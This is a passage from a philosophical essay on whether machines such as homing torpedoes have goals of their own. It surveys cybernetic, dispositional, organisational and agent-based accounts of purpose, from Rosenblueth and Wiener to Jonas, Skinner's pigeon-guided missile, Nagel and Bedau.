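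This account excludes the torpedo only if the torpedo has no beliefs or desires, and Taylor used both words very broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. A cyberneticist could reply that the torpedo "believed" in the same sense that there was a ship ahead, since it steered as though there were one. To resist this, Taylor would need to say what the man has that the torpedo lacks. He could mention that the man is surprised, or that he would now test other chairs before sitting on them. But this answer would depend heavily on an account of belief that Taylor had not yet given.

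C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff held instead, in *Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics* (1950), that purposive behaviour requires a choice among means. How much this excludes depends on what counts as a choice. A torpedo turns left when the ship is to the left and right when it is to the right, so it uses different means in different circumstances. In any one set of circumstances, however, the error fixes the turn, so the simple steering loop has only one possible output. If a choice requires more than one possible course in the same situation, the loop does not choose. Engineers could add a device that picks between a spiral and a zigzag search, perhaps at random. But we still would not know what the torpedo is looking for in an empty sea, because we can call the spiral and the zigzag "means" only if we already know the end.

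### The cat at the mousehole

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler gave these problems their best-known form in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) and in a 1963 book. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse emerges. This illustrates the difficulty of the missing goal-object. If the cat's behaviour is directed to a mouse because of some relation between the two, there has to be a mouse, but the hole may be empty.

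If we drop the requirement that the behaviour reach its goal, Tugby explains, we face a further objection that Scheffler calls the difficulty of multiple goals. If no mouse ever comes, the cat's crouching fits the hypothesis that it is after a bird just as well as the hypothesis that it is after a mouse. A successful hunt would have settled which it was after. Anyone who hopes to explain goals without mentioning minds cannot give the natural answer, that the cat intends to catch a mouse, because an intention is the sort of thing they set out to explain.

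Rosenblueth and colleagues had good reason to take failure seriously, because their machine chases a light and swings past it, and they regarded it as purposeful but faulty. If a thing has a goal only when it reaches that goal, the machine had no goal and so could not have missed one.

### Is "it seeks a ship" true in an empty sea?

When we say that a person seeks something, the thing need not exist, and whether the statement is true can depend on how we describe the thing. We can ask whether both points also hold when we say that a torpedo seeks something.

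Quine's distinction between two ways of hunting a lion also applies to a torpedo seeking a ship. On the relational reading, "the torpedo seeks a ship" means that there is a particular ship it seeks, which is false in an empty sea. On the notional reading, the sentence means that the torpedo is trying to find some ship or other, which can be true even if every ship in the world is in port. An engineer who says that the weapon is still searching would normally have the notional reading in mind.

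The torpedo's movements on this run are not enough to make the notional reading true, because a survey vehicle mapping the seabed might follow exactly the same zigzag. But if a ship came within range, the torpedo would turn towards it and the survey vehicle would carry on. So "it seeks a ship" can be true in an empty sea because of what the torpedo would do if there were a ship.

This explains the first peculiarity without giving the torpedo a mind. Sugar is soluble in water even on a planet with no water, and a mousetrap can catch mice even in a house that has none. A statement about what a thing would do in certain conditions can be true even if those conditions never occur. The torpedo can "seek" a ship that does not exist for much the same reason, whereas the knight's quest seems to require that he has the Grail in mind.

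The second peculiarity matters more to the people who launch the weapon. If a torpedo steers towards the loudest vessel within range, and that vessel is the ship that fired it, then on the relational reading the torpedo is seeking its own users' ship. That is the vessel it is steering towards, whatever anyone calls it. A gunner with orders to fire at the loudest vessel might likewise not realise that it is his own. We can say that he is aiming at his own ship, but we would add that he does not know it and would stop if told. Nothing similar is true of the torpedo unless its builders have given it some way of recognising the ship.

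On the notional reading, swapping the descriptions does make a difference. The torpedo seeks the loudest vessel but not its users' ship, because if the users stopped their engines it would turn towards the next loudest. The two descriptions apply to the same vessel now but would apply to different vessels in other circumstances, and the notional reading covers those circumstances too. This explanation is simpler than the one needed for the similar case of Lois Lane, who seeks Superman but perhaps not Clark Kent.

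A better test uses two descriptions that must always apply to the same things. Any sound wave with a frequency of 25 kilohertz has a period of 40 microseconds. A trainee sonar operator may listen for a 25-kilohertz sound and deny that he is listening for one with a period of 40 microseconds, because he has not worked out the period. If a torpedo's receiver is tuned to that sound, no possible trial could show that the torpedo is seeking a sound of that frequency but not one of that period. In this respect, "seek" applied to a simple homing weapon works like "need", not "want", in the example of the thirsty man and H2O.

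### A goal inside the weapon

Control engineers can also account for the empty sea by saying that the goal is a reference value inside the machine, not an object in its surroundings. *The Things We Do* illustrates this with a car's cruise control, where the reference value is the desired speed. If the driver sets it to 70 miles per hour and a steep hill holds the car at 66, the goal is still 70, even if the car never reaches that speed on the hill. Some control theorists go further and say that such a system controls its own input, so a torpedo controls the signals from its sensors and not its distance from a ship.

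This account explains goals not yet realised well, but it is less helpful for the torpedo in the empty sea because it gives the torpedo the wrong goal. While the torpedo searches, a program supplies one heading after another, and the rudder brings the torpedo onto each in turn. The account therefore makes these headings the torpedo's goals, rather than a ship, and the torpedo attains every one of them because its feedback works perfectly.

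We also can't tell from a reference value alone when the weapon has failed. Suppose the crew set a torpedo to run at 3 metres, but its depth gauge reads 3 metres too shallow. The torpedo settles at 6 metres, where the gauge reads 3, and passes beneath a ship whose hull reaches down 5 metres. The error measured inside the machine is zero, but we say that the torpedo ran too deep because we know the gauge reading was meant to stand for its actual depth. Tugby mentions philosophers who would add that goal-directed systems contain internal representations of their goals, which determine what the goal is even when the system never reaches it. He objects that it is hard to see how simple systems could literally have such representations.

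Anyone who locates the goal inside the machine also abandons much of the 1943 method, which disregarded the internal workings of objects. Finding a reference value usually requires opening the machine or reading its wiring diagram, and two machines that behave alike may be wired differently.

### What the weapon would do

An observer who prefers not to look inside the machine can appeal to a disposition, as the notional reading already did. A first version might say that a torpedo's goal is a ship if and only if the torpedo would steer to a ship and hit it if one came within range. Andrew Woodfield considered a repair of this kind in 1976, though he did not hold the theory he was repairing. But philosophers have found counterexamples to nearly every way of stating the disposition, and Tugby shows that they closely match older and newer counterexamples about dispositions such as fragility.

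Sometimes a disposition disappears just when it is tested. Tugby imagines a cat whose owner would offer it salmon whenever a mouse appeared, so that it lost interest in the mouse. The cat is waiting for a mouse now, even though it would not catch one. Likewise, a technician at a test range might have orders to cut the torpedo's power as soon as a ship approached. David Lewis's general remedy for dispositions is to ask what would happen if the thing kept the relevant internal properties for long enough. With its power on and its circuits unchanged, the torpedo would home in on the ship. But a steel net around an anchored ship will also stop a torpedo, and it does so without altering anything inside it.

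We could add that the torpedo would hit the ship if there were no obstacles, but we would then have to define an obstacle. A complete list would never end, and if an obstacle is whatever would prevent a hit, the statement becomes trivial, because it means only that the torpedo would hit the ship unless something stopped it. A more promising approach, which Tugby credits to Manley and Wasserman, requires only that a thing would produce the result in a suitable proportion of cases. Engineers rate weapons in a similar way, by the share of trial shots that hit. Someone must still decide which trials are fair and what share is enough, and for a weapon this will usually be the people who commissioned it.

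Scheffler's second difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed about the trials. His cat would have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, but it was not crouching there for cream. Similarly, a torpedo that would steer towards a ship would also steer towards anything else that makes the right noise, including a decoy. Its dispositions support only the claim that it seeks a source of that noise. To conclude that it seeks a ship, we have to add that its designers built it to find ships, and it is disputable whether a goal it has on those grounds is its own.

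Tugby discusses Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that systematically misses its aim and wounds its prey instead of killing it. If we judge goals by what a thing would do, the bird's goal is to wound. By the same test, the goal of the torpedo with the faulty gauge is to pass a metre beneath the hull, since it would do so in trial after trial. One can at least suggest that the bird is trying to kill and failing, but in the torpedo's case it was the designers and the crew who were trying to do something else.

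Defining a weapon's goal by its dispositions preserves more of the 1943 method than defining it by reference values, because observers can learn dispositions from trials without examining the weapon's insides. But the goal can then no longer be the final condition the weapon actually reaches, and Lewis's remedy brings back the internal properties that Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to ignore. A single run is also no longer enough to identify a purpose. Someone who watched one torpedo cross an empty sea, and knew nothing about others like it, could not tell whether it was searching for ships or surveying the seabed.

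## Is the goal the weapon's own?

Suppose years of trials have settled that a torpedo's goal is to hit ships, because it steers towards them and usually hits them. The goal might still belong to the navy that assigned it and not to the torpedo. Hans Jonas, a German-Jewish philosopher who had studied under Martin Heidegger, argued for a view of this kind in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). Nahas sees a fear of technology's destructive powers behind the critique, but Jonas's arguments do not depend on that fear.

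### Jonas on the torpedo

Jonas warned readers about the word "seeking", which implies a seeker with an aim. A writer who calls a torpedo "target-seeking" has already assumed what he needs to prove. "Self" causes similar trouble in compounds such as "self-regulating". A self-closing door closes without anyone pushing it, but nobody concludes that it has a self. In a passage that Nahas quotes, Jonas called the terminology of cybernetics "intentionally ambiguous and metaphorical". "Intentionally" seems unfair to Rosenblueth and colleagues, who defined their terms, but readers may still take those terms in their ordinary sense.

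He also objected to defining a goal as a "final condition", because an outside observer can find a final condition for any process that ends. A clock runs down, and a hot stove cools to room temperature. If a goal is only a final condition, then the clock's goal is to stop and the stove's is to cool. Rosenblueth and colleagues had denied that a clock moves towards a final condition, but that is true only while someone keeps winding it. The owner regards stopping as a failure because he knows what he wants the clock for.

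The cyberneticists could answer that neither the clock nor the stove corrects its course. Jonas took feedback seriously and conceded a real difference between a torpedo that a magnet pulls towards its target and one that a signal steers. The magnet supplies the force that moves the first torpedo. A ship's noise supplies hardly any force to the second, whose own motor and rudder drive and steer it. Its response depends on how the builders connected them to the receiver. Crossing the connections would reverse that response, whereas no rewiring will make a magnet repel a lump of iron. The steered torpedo therefore has an organisation that the other lacks, but this does not establish whose purpose the organisation serves.

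To answer that, Jonas imagined a human pilot steering a vessel towards a target. The pilot has a purpose and the vessel is his instrument, even if he uses mechanical sensors and controls. The two have not merged "into one purposive whole". If a mechanism replaces him and turns the same signals into the same rudder movements, a cyberneticist has to locate the purpose either in the new mechanism or in the whole assembly. Jonas rejected both options. Sachs explains in a draft paper, *Naturalized Teleology* (2022), that for Jonas the new mechanism is a mechanical part like the rest, no better able to resist decay, and that it makes no sense for purpose to pass suddenly to the torpedo as a whole.

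This last step is weaker than it looks, because a whole can have purposes that its parts lack. No single cell in the pilot's body has the purpose of reaching the target, but the pilot does. Jonas needs another reason to say that the pilot is such a whole and the torpedo is not.

Jonas also argued that feedback between eye and hand explains how the pilot stays on course, but not why he is going there. If the pilot is merely following orders, a description of his inputs and outputs may fit him fairly well, but it leaves out his commander's purpose. The commander may have orders too. Jonas thought this regress ends only with people's "ultimate concerns; the ends by which we live", and he found nothing in the steering mechanism that could take their place.

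Jonas also held that when a machine misses, it misses our goal. The patient with purpose tremor who spills his water has failed at something he was trying to do. When the toy steering loop with *k* = 2.2 swings ever wider, it is steering badly if the engineer wanted it to follow a ship, but succeeding if the engineer wanted a practice target that weaves about. The growing error is in the circuit whatever anyone wants, as a cyberneticist can reply, but it is only a difference between two numbers, and a large difference is no worse for the device than a small one.

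### What an organism has at stake

According to Jonas, an organism has ends of its own because it must keep acting to go on existing. A pigeon has to breathe, eat and continually replace the material of its body, and it dies if it stops for long. Food matters to the pigeon because the pigeon needs it to stay alive. "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal", Jonas wrote in a later essay. A torpedo, like a stone, does not have to do anything to go on existing, and it can sit in storage for years. Sachs takes the crux of Jonas's critique to be that cybernetics has no concept of need, concern or interest.

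Cyberneticists replied that need is itself a matter of feedback. W. Ross Ashby compared the variables an organism must keep in balance to the dials a ship's crew must keep within a given range. On this view, hunger is an error signal and eating is the correction. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin likewise argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. If organisms were nothing more than that, a pigeon would have purposes for the same reason as a torpedo, but more of them.

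But the comparison with the ship leaves out why the readings matter. The readings on the ship's dials matter because people on board, or people waiting for the cargo, need the ship. Without them, it is hard to say why one reading would be better than another. For the pigeon, some readings are obviously worse than others because they mean that it dies.

The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem and his student Gilbert Simondon objected that organisms do more than hold variables steady. Canguilhem, who had trained in medicine, emphasised that an organism can adopt new norms when its circumstances change, as a sick person does in learning to live with an illness. He thought a machine is in one sense more purposive than an organism, because its makers gave it a single rigid purpose. Simondon held that a living thing uses stability as a means, and also solves problems by changing its own internal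 structure. An engineer could answer that one feedback loop can reset the reference value of another, and that a machine might even rebuild some of its own circuits. The objection is therefore stronger against the torpedo of 1943 than against machines in general.

### The naval officer and the pigeons

According to Nahas, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr said in *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (1974) that the naval officer, not the torpedo, determines the target. Mayr likewise held that the person who sets a thermostat really initiates its behaviour. He also compared a torpedo in storage to a poison. Someone could use the poison to kill, but that potential does not make it goal-directed.

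The remark about the officer does not settle whether the goal is the torpedo's own, because an officer may also determine a gunner's target, and the gunner still has purposes of his own while he aims. Mayr needed to say what the gunner has that the torpedo lacks, and for living things he appealed to a genetic program. But in his earlier article "Cause and Effect in Biology", which *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993) excerpts, he had written that an individual's purposive action, insofar as it rests on the individual's genetic code, is "no more nor less purposive" than the actions of a suitably programmed computer. On that basis, a program in a torpedo should be as good a source of purpose as one in an animal. Nahas objects that a program is itself an artefact and has a purpose only because someone designed it, so the comparison cannot explain how organisms come to have purposes of their own.

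During the Second World War, an American team tried to put animals with goals of their own inside a weapon. *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes how the team trained pigeons to steer a gliding missile called the Pelican. A lens in the nose threw an image of the target onto a translucent plate. A harnessed pigeon pecked at the image because its trainers had rewarded it with grain for doing so, and each peck jarred open air valves at the edges of the plate. When the image was centred, all four valves let in the same amount of air. If it moved even a quarter of an inch off centre, the valves on one side let in more, and the difference corrected the steering.

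The birds were good at this. One held the simulated missile on a street intersection in an aerial map for five minutes, and an expert who saw graphs from the simulator said the results were better than radar. But when a committee of leading scientists watched a pigeon track an image perfectly, they struggled not to laugh, and the government dropped the project.

On almost any account of goals, the pigeons had some. They needed food, and their trainers relied on that need to keep them pecking. But none of the birds was trying to hit a ship. They could learn to peck just as steadily at the street intersection or at a pattern bulldozed into sandy soil in New Jersey. Skinner calls the animal in such a project an "unwitting hero". We might even doubt that grain was always the goal, because pigeons from the project still pecked at the target after six years of inactivity and continued for some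 time without a reward.

The three pigeons steering the Pelican would have been pursuing food, while the navy had assigned the weapon its purpose. The weapon would not have acquired the pigeons' goal, and the pigeons would not have shared the navy's. Jonas imagined replacing a pilot with a mechanism. Skinner's team did the reverse by putting living creatures where a mechanism might have gone, and this did not give the weapon a purpose of its own. That fits Jonas's position but complicates the example of the pilot, because we can't assume that the purpose of a steered vehicle belongs to whatever is steering it. The Pelican's purpose would have belonged to people who were not on board.

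The design had room for three birds, each with its own lens and plate, and the steering followed the majority. Skinner gives the example of a missile falling towards two ships. If two birds pecked at the image of one ship and the third at the other, the missile would steer towards the first. The team later worked out a system that would punish the third bird for its "minority opinion" until it switched. No bird had any opinion about which ship to sink, though an observer might think that something on board had decided. A cyberneticist can also use this example to show how a whole can steer consistently towards an object when no part has that object as its goal, as a person's cells do not have the person's goals.

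A weapon's steering alone does not show whether the purpose belongs to the weapon as a whole. Skinner says that animals were used because they were expendable, not because they were more sensitive than people, and remarks that the kamikaze "did very well". Three gliders could follow the same path into the side of a ship, one steered by a man who has resolved to die in the attack, one by pigeons and one by a radar set. Although the paths are identical, hitting the ship is the man's own purpose but not the pigeons' and, on Jonas's view, not the radar set's either.

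### Could a machine have ends of its own?

Jonas's account of organisms suggests testing whether a machine must keep acting to go on existing, but this test is too loose. An unmanned boat with a leaking hull and a solar-powered pump would sink if the pump stopped, yet few people would say that the boat therefore has an interest in staying afloat.

Sachs defends a stricter version, which he takes from recent theoretical biology, particularly the work of Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. In an organism, the structures that channel its processes also help to maintain one another. For example, the heart pushes blood through the vessels, and the blood brings oxygen to the heart and the vessels. This mutual maintenance is called organisational closure. An organism is also open, because it needs matter and energy from outside. On this theory, organisational closure and this openness are together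 enough to explain the purposes of living things.

The leaking boat fails the stricter test because the pump does not renew the solar panels or itself. A torpedo fails even more clearly, because it does nothing to maintain its parts and destroys them if the attack succeeds. But the definition does not require a system to have living tissue or ancestors. A machine that gathered its own fuel, made its own replacement parts and fell apart if it stopped doing so would seem to qualify. Sachs thinks Jonas was right that simple feedback is insufficient, but wrong to conclude that no circular process could account for an organism's needs.

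Jonas would probably have resisted the extension to machines. He held that "life can be known only by life", because we recognise need in other creatures through our own experience of being living bodies. He thought a disembodied observer who knew all the laws of physics would see an organism as a temporary arrangement of particles. If he was right, we have little basis for judging whether an unfamiliar machine has needs. Someone who feels no kinship with a self-repairing machine may be noticing that it has no needs, or may just lack imagination.

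Even if a machine passed the test, not every purpose it carried out would be its own. Suppose the self-repairing machine is an uncrewed warship whose owners have programmed it to attack submarines. Finding fuel and mending its hull might be its own goals. But attacking submarines would no more be its own goal than hitting ships was the pigeons', unless the attacks somehow helped keep the warship running, for instance by supplying it with scrap metal.

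However, survival cannot be the only goal a living thing has. Some salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die, and a soldier may deliberately give his life. Nahas objects that the organisational theory takes too narrow a view of what organisms pursue. On his account, an agent pursues a way of life, made up of many goal-directed activities that fit together across its life cycle. Staying alive is usually necessary for this, but not every activity has to serve survival.

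A machine's origin in someone else's plans does not seem to rule out a purpose of its own, although Simondon insisted that servomechanisms are "still artificial", however alive they seem. Skinner's team deliberately shaped the birds' pecking, but the birds' hunger was still their own. Parents may have a child because they want an heir to the farm, and the child can still grow up with other ambitions. If chemists assembled a bacterium from bottled ingredients, and it fed and divided like any other, it would be odd to deny it whatever purposes natural bacteria have.

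The absence of a designer does not settle the matter either. Suppose a storm in a scrapyard happened to assemble a working torpedo and sweep it out to sea. No one would have assigned it a purpose, and by Jonas's standard it would have none of its own, yet it would home on the next ship as well as any other torpedo. Rosenblueth and Wiener would say that homing is enough for it to have a goal. Jonas could accept that the torpedo homes and still deny that it has a goal of its own, because he thought a goal has to matter in some way to the thing that has it. Rosenblueth and Wiener's definitions do not require this.

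### Assigned purposes and agents

The cyberneticists used machines to explain how organisms can have purposes. Nahas argues that we must instead explain the purposes of machines through those of agents, because a tool has a purpose only as a means to some agent's goal. Searle similarly thinks that the meaning of words depends on minds.

Nahas illustrates his account with two soldiers under fire, one saved by a helmet and the other by a Bible he happens to be carrying. Both objects stop a bullet, but only the helmet is for stopping bullets. The goal of staying alive explains why the first soldier is wearing a helmet, but not why the second is carrying a Bible. If a soldier picked up a piece of metal and used it as a shield, it too would be for stopping bullets, although no one had designed it for that.

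On this account, it makes no sense to ask what a thing is for without at least implying for whom and in what activity. A torpedo may be for sinking ships when a crew fires it, and for teaching visitors about the war when a museum displays it. Nahas gives the designer's intentions no special authority outside the activity of designing. Suppose a torpedo circles back and sinks the ship that fired it. The crew's goals explain why it was in the water, but sinking their own ship was not a means to any of those goals. It was an accident, just as it was an accident that the Bible stopped the bullet.

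This is convincing as an account of assigned purposes, since nobody could assign a purpose unless some agents already had purposes. But a cyberneticist could accept it and still say that the torpedo has another goal because of its feedback. To rule that out, Nahas relies on the claim that only agents have purposes of their own, and on his account of what an agent is. A pigeon feeds, roosts, escapes from hawks and raises its young, and these activities fit together into a way of life, whereas a torpedo only makes one run.

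This contrast is plausible, but it does not establish exactly where agency begins. Feeding and escaping count as parts of a way of life partly because they are goal-directed, so we need to recognise goal-directed activity before we can use a way of life to identify agents. A cyberneticist will then ask why the torpedo's steering is not a simple case of such activity. Nahas builds on an ecological approach that treats agency as observable, and he acknowledges that this approach risks leaving unclear when it applies.

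We can also question the claim that living things in general have goals. In *Goal attributions in biology*, Samir Okasha asks whether statements that attribute goals to organisms are literally true and, if not, whether they reflect a bias that scientists should avoid or a valuable heuristic. If they are only a heuristic when applied to amoebas or trees, Nahas could no longer base assigned purposes on the purposes of living things in general. The torpedo would still have its assigned purpose, because the people who build and fire it really do want to sink ships. But only things with minds would have purposes of their own, so the amoeba would have none, just like the torpedo.

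## Can goal-directedness be defined without mentioning a mind?

Rosenblueth and colleagues had explained goal-directedness in terms of feedback, but Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that they and their critics had accepted that concept largely on intuitive grounds. From about 1950, other philosophers looked for a pattern in what goal-directed things do, whatever their internal mechanism. They hoped to describe this pattern in physical terms, without mentioning desires, beliefs or designers. If they had succeeded, saying that a torpedo has a goal would be as plain a statement of fact as saying that it has a battery.

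### Plasticity, persistence and directive correlation

R. B. Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed in 1953 that plasticity is the mark of goal-directed behaviour. Behaviour is plastic if it leads to the same goal in different circumstances, as when a torpedo can reach a ship from the north or the south. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, paired plasticity with persistence. A system is persistent if it adjusts its behaviour when something threatens to keep it from the goal. The toy steering loop with *k* = 0.5 has both properties.

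Neither property requires complete success. Bedau writes in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that, on this approach, a system need only get ever closer to its goal or oscillate around it. This standard is generous, because even the loop with *k* = 2, which never settles, meets it by oscillating around an error of zero.

Nagel used persistence to argue against Mayr, who had explained goal-directed behaviour by an internal program. As Suppes (2012) recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which a program may control but which does not persist towards anything. A torpedo whose rudder follows a fixed timetable is similar, because it does not correct its course if a current pushes it away.

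In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff, a theorist of biology, had already defined a more exact notion, directive correlation. Suppose a torpedo is approaching a ship whose captain can turn left, hold his course or turn right. Let *c* be his choice, *e*(*c*) the place where the ship will be half a minute later, and *r*(*c*) the place the torpedo will have reached by then. The torpedo hits if *r* = *e*. Its movement is directively correlated with the ship's, with respect to a hit, if *r*(*c*) = *e*(*c*) for every *c* in some range and both places vary with *c*. Suppose the three choices put the ship 50 metres to the left, straight ahead, or 50 metres to the right. A homing torpedo reaches the matching place each time, whereas an unguided one always ends up straight ahead. If the captain holds his course, both hit, but only the homing torpedo would also have hit if he had turned.

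Perry's formula for the thermostat, *E* + *R* = *C*, expressed part of this idea. Sommerhoff added that the response and the circumstances it must match both depend on something earlier, in this case the captain's choice. The definition contains no mental words. It also allows for degrees, because a torpedo may match the ship's movements over a wide or narrow range of turns.

### Doing whatever would bring the goal about

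In 1964 the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who attacked the 1943 article) suggested a definition based on the actions available to the animal. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, states it compactly. An animal is *A*/*G* if its situation and makeup are such that, if it soon does *A*, it will become *G* shortly afterwards. It has *G* as its goal if, for any action *A* within its power, it does *A* whenever it is *A*/*G*. For example, an animal whose goal is eating will kill when killing leads to eating and climb when climbing does.

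No animal satisfies this definition as it stands. Bennett says he could set up a situation in which an animal gets its food only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. The animal won't do so, because it has no information that this would work. Bennett therefore requires only that the animal does *A* when it has the information that it is *A*/*G*. He says the fact is then "registered" on the animal, and he treats belief as a special kind of registration.

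A definition that covers weapons needs the same repair. Suppose a ship lies behind a breakwater, and a torpedo could reach it only by steering away from the ship's noise and through a gap in the wall. A simple torpedo runs into the wall. We could say that it did not register the gap, so its failure does not count against its having the goal. But this would excuse any failure unless we could say independently what a torpedo registers. Chisholm's attempts to define expectation ran into a similar problem when he had to add what Jones takes the woman at the station to be. A definition that does not mention minds would have to explain registration by its causes and effects, without assuming that the system understands anything.

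Bennett also asks when it is worth describing behaviour in terms of goals. Suppose an animal seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards, but we find that a certain chemical smell always makes it move certain muscles, and that this rule covers every case we had attributed to that goal. Bennett thinks we should then drop the goal description, because the chemical rule explains the same behaviour with more basic concepts. This holds whether the animal learned the response or was born with it. To defend the goal description, we would have to show that the animal still escaped when we gave it other evidence of leopards or made some other movement necessary for escape.

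A simple homing torpedo does badly on this test because one rule, that the rudder moves towards the side where the sound is stronger, covers every turn it makes. A weapon that could follow a ship's sound, wake or magnetism, and could dive, circle or wait, would do better, since its movements might have nothing in common except that they tended to bring it to a ship. Bennett thinks a description in terms of goals might fail even if it took two or three mechanical rules to cover the same behaviour, but he gives no exact limit. Some later formal tests for agents make a similar comparison statistically.

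Whether a weapon counts as goal-directed by this test may therefore depend on how much we know about it. Nagel similarly points out, in a passage that Suppes quotes, that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and reclassified them when physics improved. A captain trying to dodge a torpedo may need to think of it as seeking his ship, while the engineer who built it can use the rule about the rudder instead.

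### The marble in the bowl

Nagel admitted that almost any process that restores an equilibrium is both plastic and persistent. Examples include a marble that always returns to the bottom of its bowl and a pendulum that returns to rest after a gust of wind. He thought the term "goal-directed" would no longer distinguish anything if it applied to all such processes.

Wanting the marble to reach the bottom of the bowl does not make the marble goal-directed, just as betting on where a raindrop will run down a window does not give the raindrop a goal. Bedau also objects to making goals depend on people's interests, because living things nobody has discovered presumably have goals too, and because goals would then disappear if human beings did.

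Nagel thought the marble was too simple, and he added the condition that the variables in a goal-directed system be independent, so that any value of one can occur with any value of another at the same moment. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up, reducing its steam. If the governor is disconnected, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Likewise, if the wire to a torpedo's rudder is cut, the rudder can point anywhere, wherever the ship is. But the marble's position in the bowl seems to determine how hard gravity pulls it back.

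### Six conditions and some odd pendulums

Bedau finds it unclear which variables have to be independent, and he tries six versions of the condition. The first requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. The marble fails this condition, but a pendulum meets it if it hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, or from a balloon, where gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Neither pendulum seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary one.

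The second version requires at least two independent forces to restore the goal-state. The rubber and balloon pendulums fail because only gravity restores them. The system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90 per cent water passes because, in Nagel's simplified description, the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also passes. The third version requires the restoring forces to be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds separately to the water in the blood.

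The fourth version requires the disturbance and the correction to be independent of each other. Most goal-directed systems fail this requirement, because a working thermostat, for example, must supply more heat when the room loses more. In the fifth version, Nagel therefore made an exception for any balance between the two that the system itself brings about through its structure. Bedau replies that the marble's behaviour depends on structure too, since nothing brings the marble back if you smash the bowl. One might object that smashing the bowl destroys the correction, whereas disconnecting a governor leaves its arms free to move. But if you turn the bowl upside down instead, the marble rolls away from the point to which it used to return, much as a torpedo with crossed wires turns away from the ship.

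The sixth version requires that the causal connection between disturbance and correction not be simple and direct. Bedau says that a guided missile and a woodpecker searching for grubs meet this requirement and that the marble does not. His counterexample is a complicated contraption with no goal, made of coupled pendulums, an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a rubber band whose length varies with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

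We can put a marble, a thermostat that controls only a furnace, and a torpedo with a single rudder through all of these tests.

| Condition | Marble | Thermostat | Torpedo | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity and persistence | passes | passes | passes | admits nearly every return to equilibrium |
| 1. Two independent variables | fails | passes | passes | admits the rubber and balloon pendulums |
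| 2. Two independent restoring forces | fails | fails | fails | admits the magnetic pendulum |
| 3. Coordinated restoring forces | fails | fails | fails | excludes the kidneys and muscles |
| 4. Correction independent of disturbance | fails | fails | fails | excludes most goal-directed systems |
| 5. The same, except for balance due to structure | passes | passes | passes | admits the marble |
| 6. No simple and direct connection | fails | passes | passes | admits the elaborate pendulum |

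The thermostat and the torpedo fail the second and third conditions because each has only one means of correction, the furnace or the rudder. Only the first and sixth conditions separate them from the marble, and pendulums that nobody would call goal-directed also meet both.

Bedau concludes that adding complexity to a thing without a goal can never give it one. His pendulums support this, but most of his additions have nothing to do with correcting the bob. If we instead added a sensor that measured how far the bob had swung and switched on whichever magnet would pull it back, the pendulum would resemble a thermostat, and it would no longer be obvious that it had no goal. The pendulums show that complexity is not enough, but they don't rule out that some particular causal structure might be. Bedau offers a general argument against all such conditions elsewhere.

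### Behaviour that occurs because it works

In the 1970s, Larry Wright built on Charles Taylor's idea by looking at why the behaviour occurs. On his account, something behaves as it does for the sake of *G* if the behaviour tends to bring about *G*, and occurs because it tends to bring about *G*. Since a tendency is enough, the account can cover a hunt in which the prey never appears, which was one of Scheffler's difficulties. The marble's rolling tends to bring it to rest at the bottom of the bowl, but that does not seem to be why it rolls. If the bowl had a hole at the bottom, the marble would still roll down and drop through.

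For the torpedo, the answer depends on what "because" means. Saying that it turned left because that was the way to the ship might mean only that it would have turned right if the ship had been on the right. In that sense, the marble also rolled left because that was the way to the bottom. A stronger sense, which excludes the marble, is that the torpedo's steering works as it does because steering of that kind tends to lead to hits. This is true of an ordinary torpedo, since its engineers kept the circuits that produced hits in trials and threw out the others.

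Wright's definition does not mention minds, and in living things natural selection can do what engineers do for the torpedo. But the torpedo's tendency to hit ships explains its steering only because people noticed that tendency and wanted it. A torpedo that a storm assembled in a scrapyard would fail Wright's test in the stronger sense, even though it would steer the same way.

According to Suppes, Nagel objected that Wright had modelled the functions of organs too closely on functions that people consciously have in mind, although natural selection is not an agent. The objection applies much less to weapons, because their designers do have functions in mind.

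### For whom is a hit good?

Bedau argues that the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour need not be of any value to anyone or anything. He tests this with cases where the motion is the same but has value. If a creature kept its balance using an organ that worked like a marble in a bowl, the organ's behaviour would benefit the creature and would be part of a goal-directed system. The same is true if people put an ordinary marble and bowl on a table to find out how steady the table is, because the marble's rolling then serves their goal.

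Bedau calls something "good for" a beneficiary when it promotes the beneficiary's own interests, which do not depend on what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant has no attitude towards it. Water also keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off. Calling something "good for" a beneficiary is not a moral judgment, so a hit can be good for a crew even if they had no right to fire.

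A torpedo is more like the whirlpool than the plant. It has no interests that a hit could serve, and the hit destroys it. If the hit is good for anyone, it is good for the crew or their country. Like the marble on the table, the torpedo is then part of a larger goal-directed system, one that includes its users.

Yet a hit may benefit nobody. The ship may be carrying prisoners from the crew's own side, and the sinking may prolong a war that everyone loses. In a note, Bedau allows for such cases by saying that an appropriate person may merely have believed the result valuable or intended it to be. He also treats value as necessary but not sufficient, so the sinking doesn't become the torpedo's goal just because a rival shipowner happens to profit from it. Bedau can explain a plant's goals without mentioning a mind, but he can explain the goal of a weapon that benefits no one only by appealing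 to what somebody believed or intended.

### Guidance from outside

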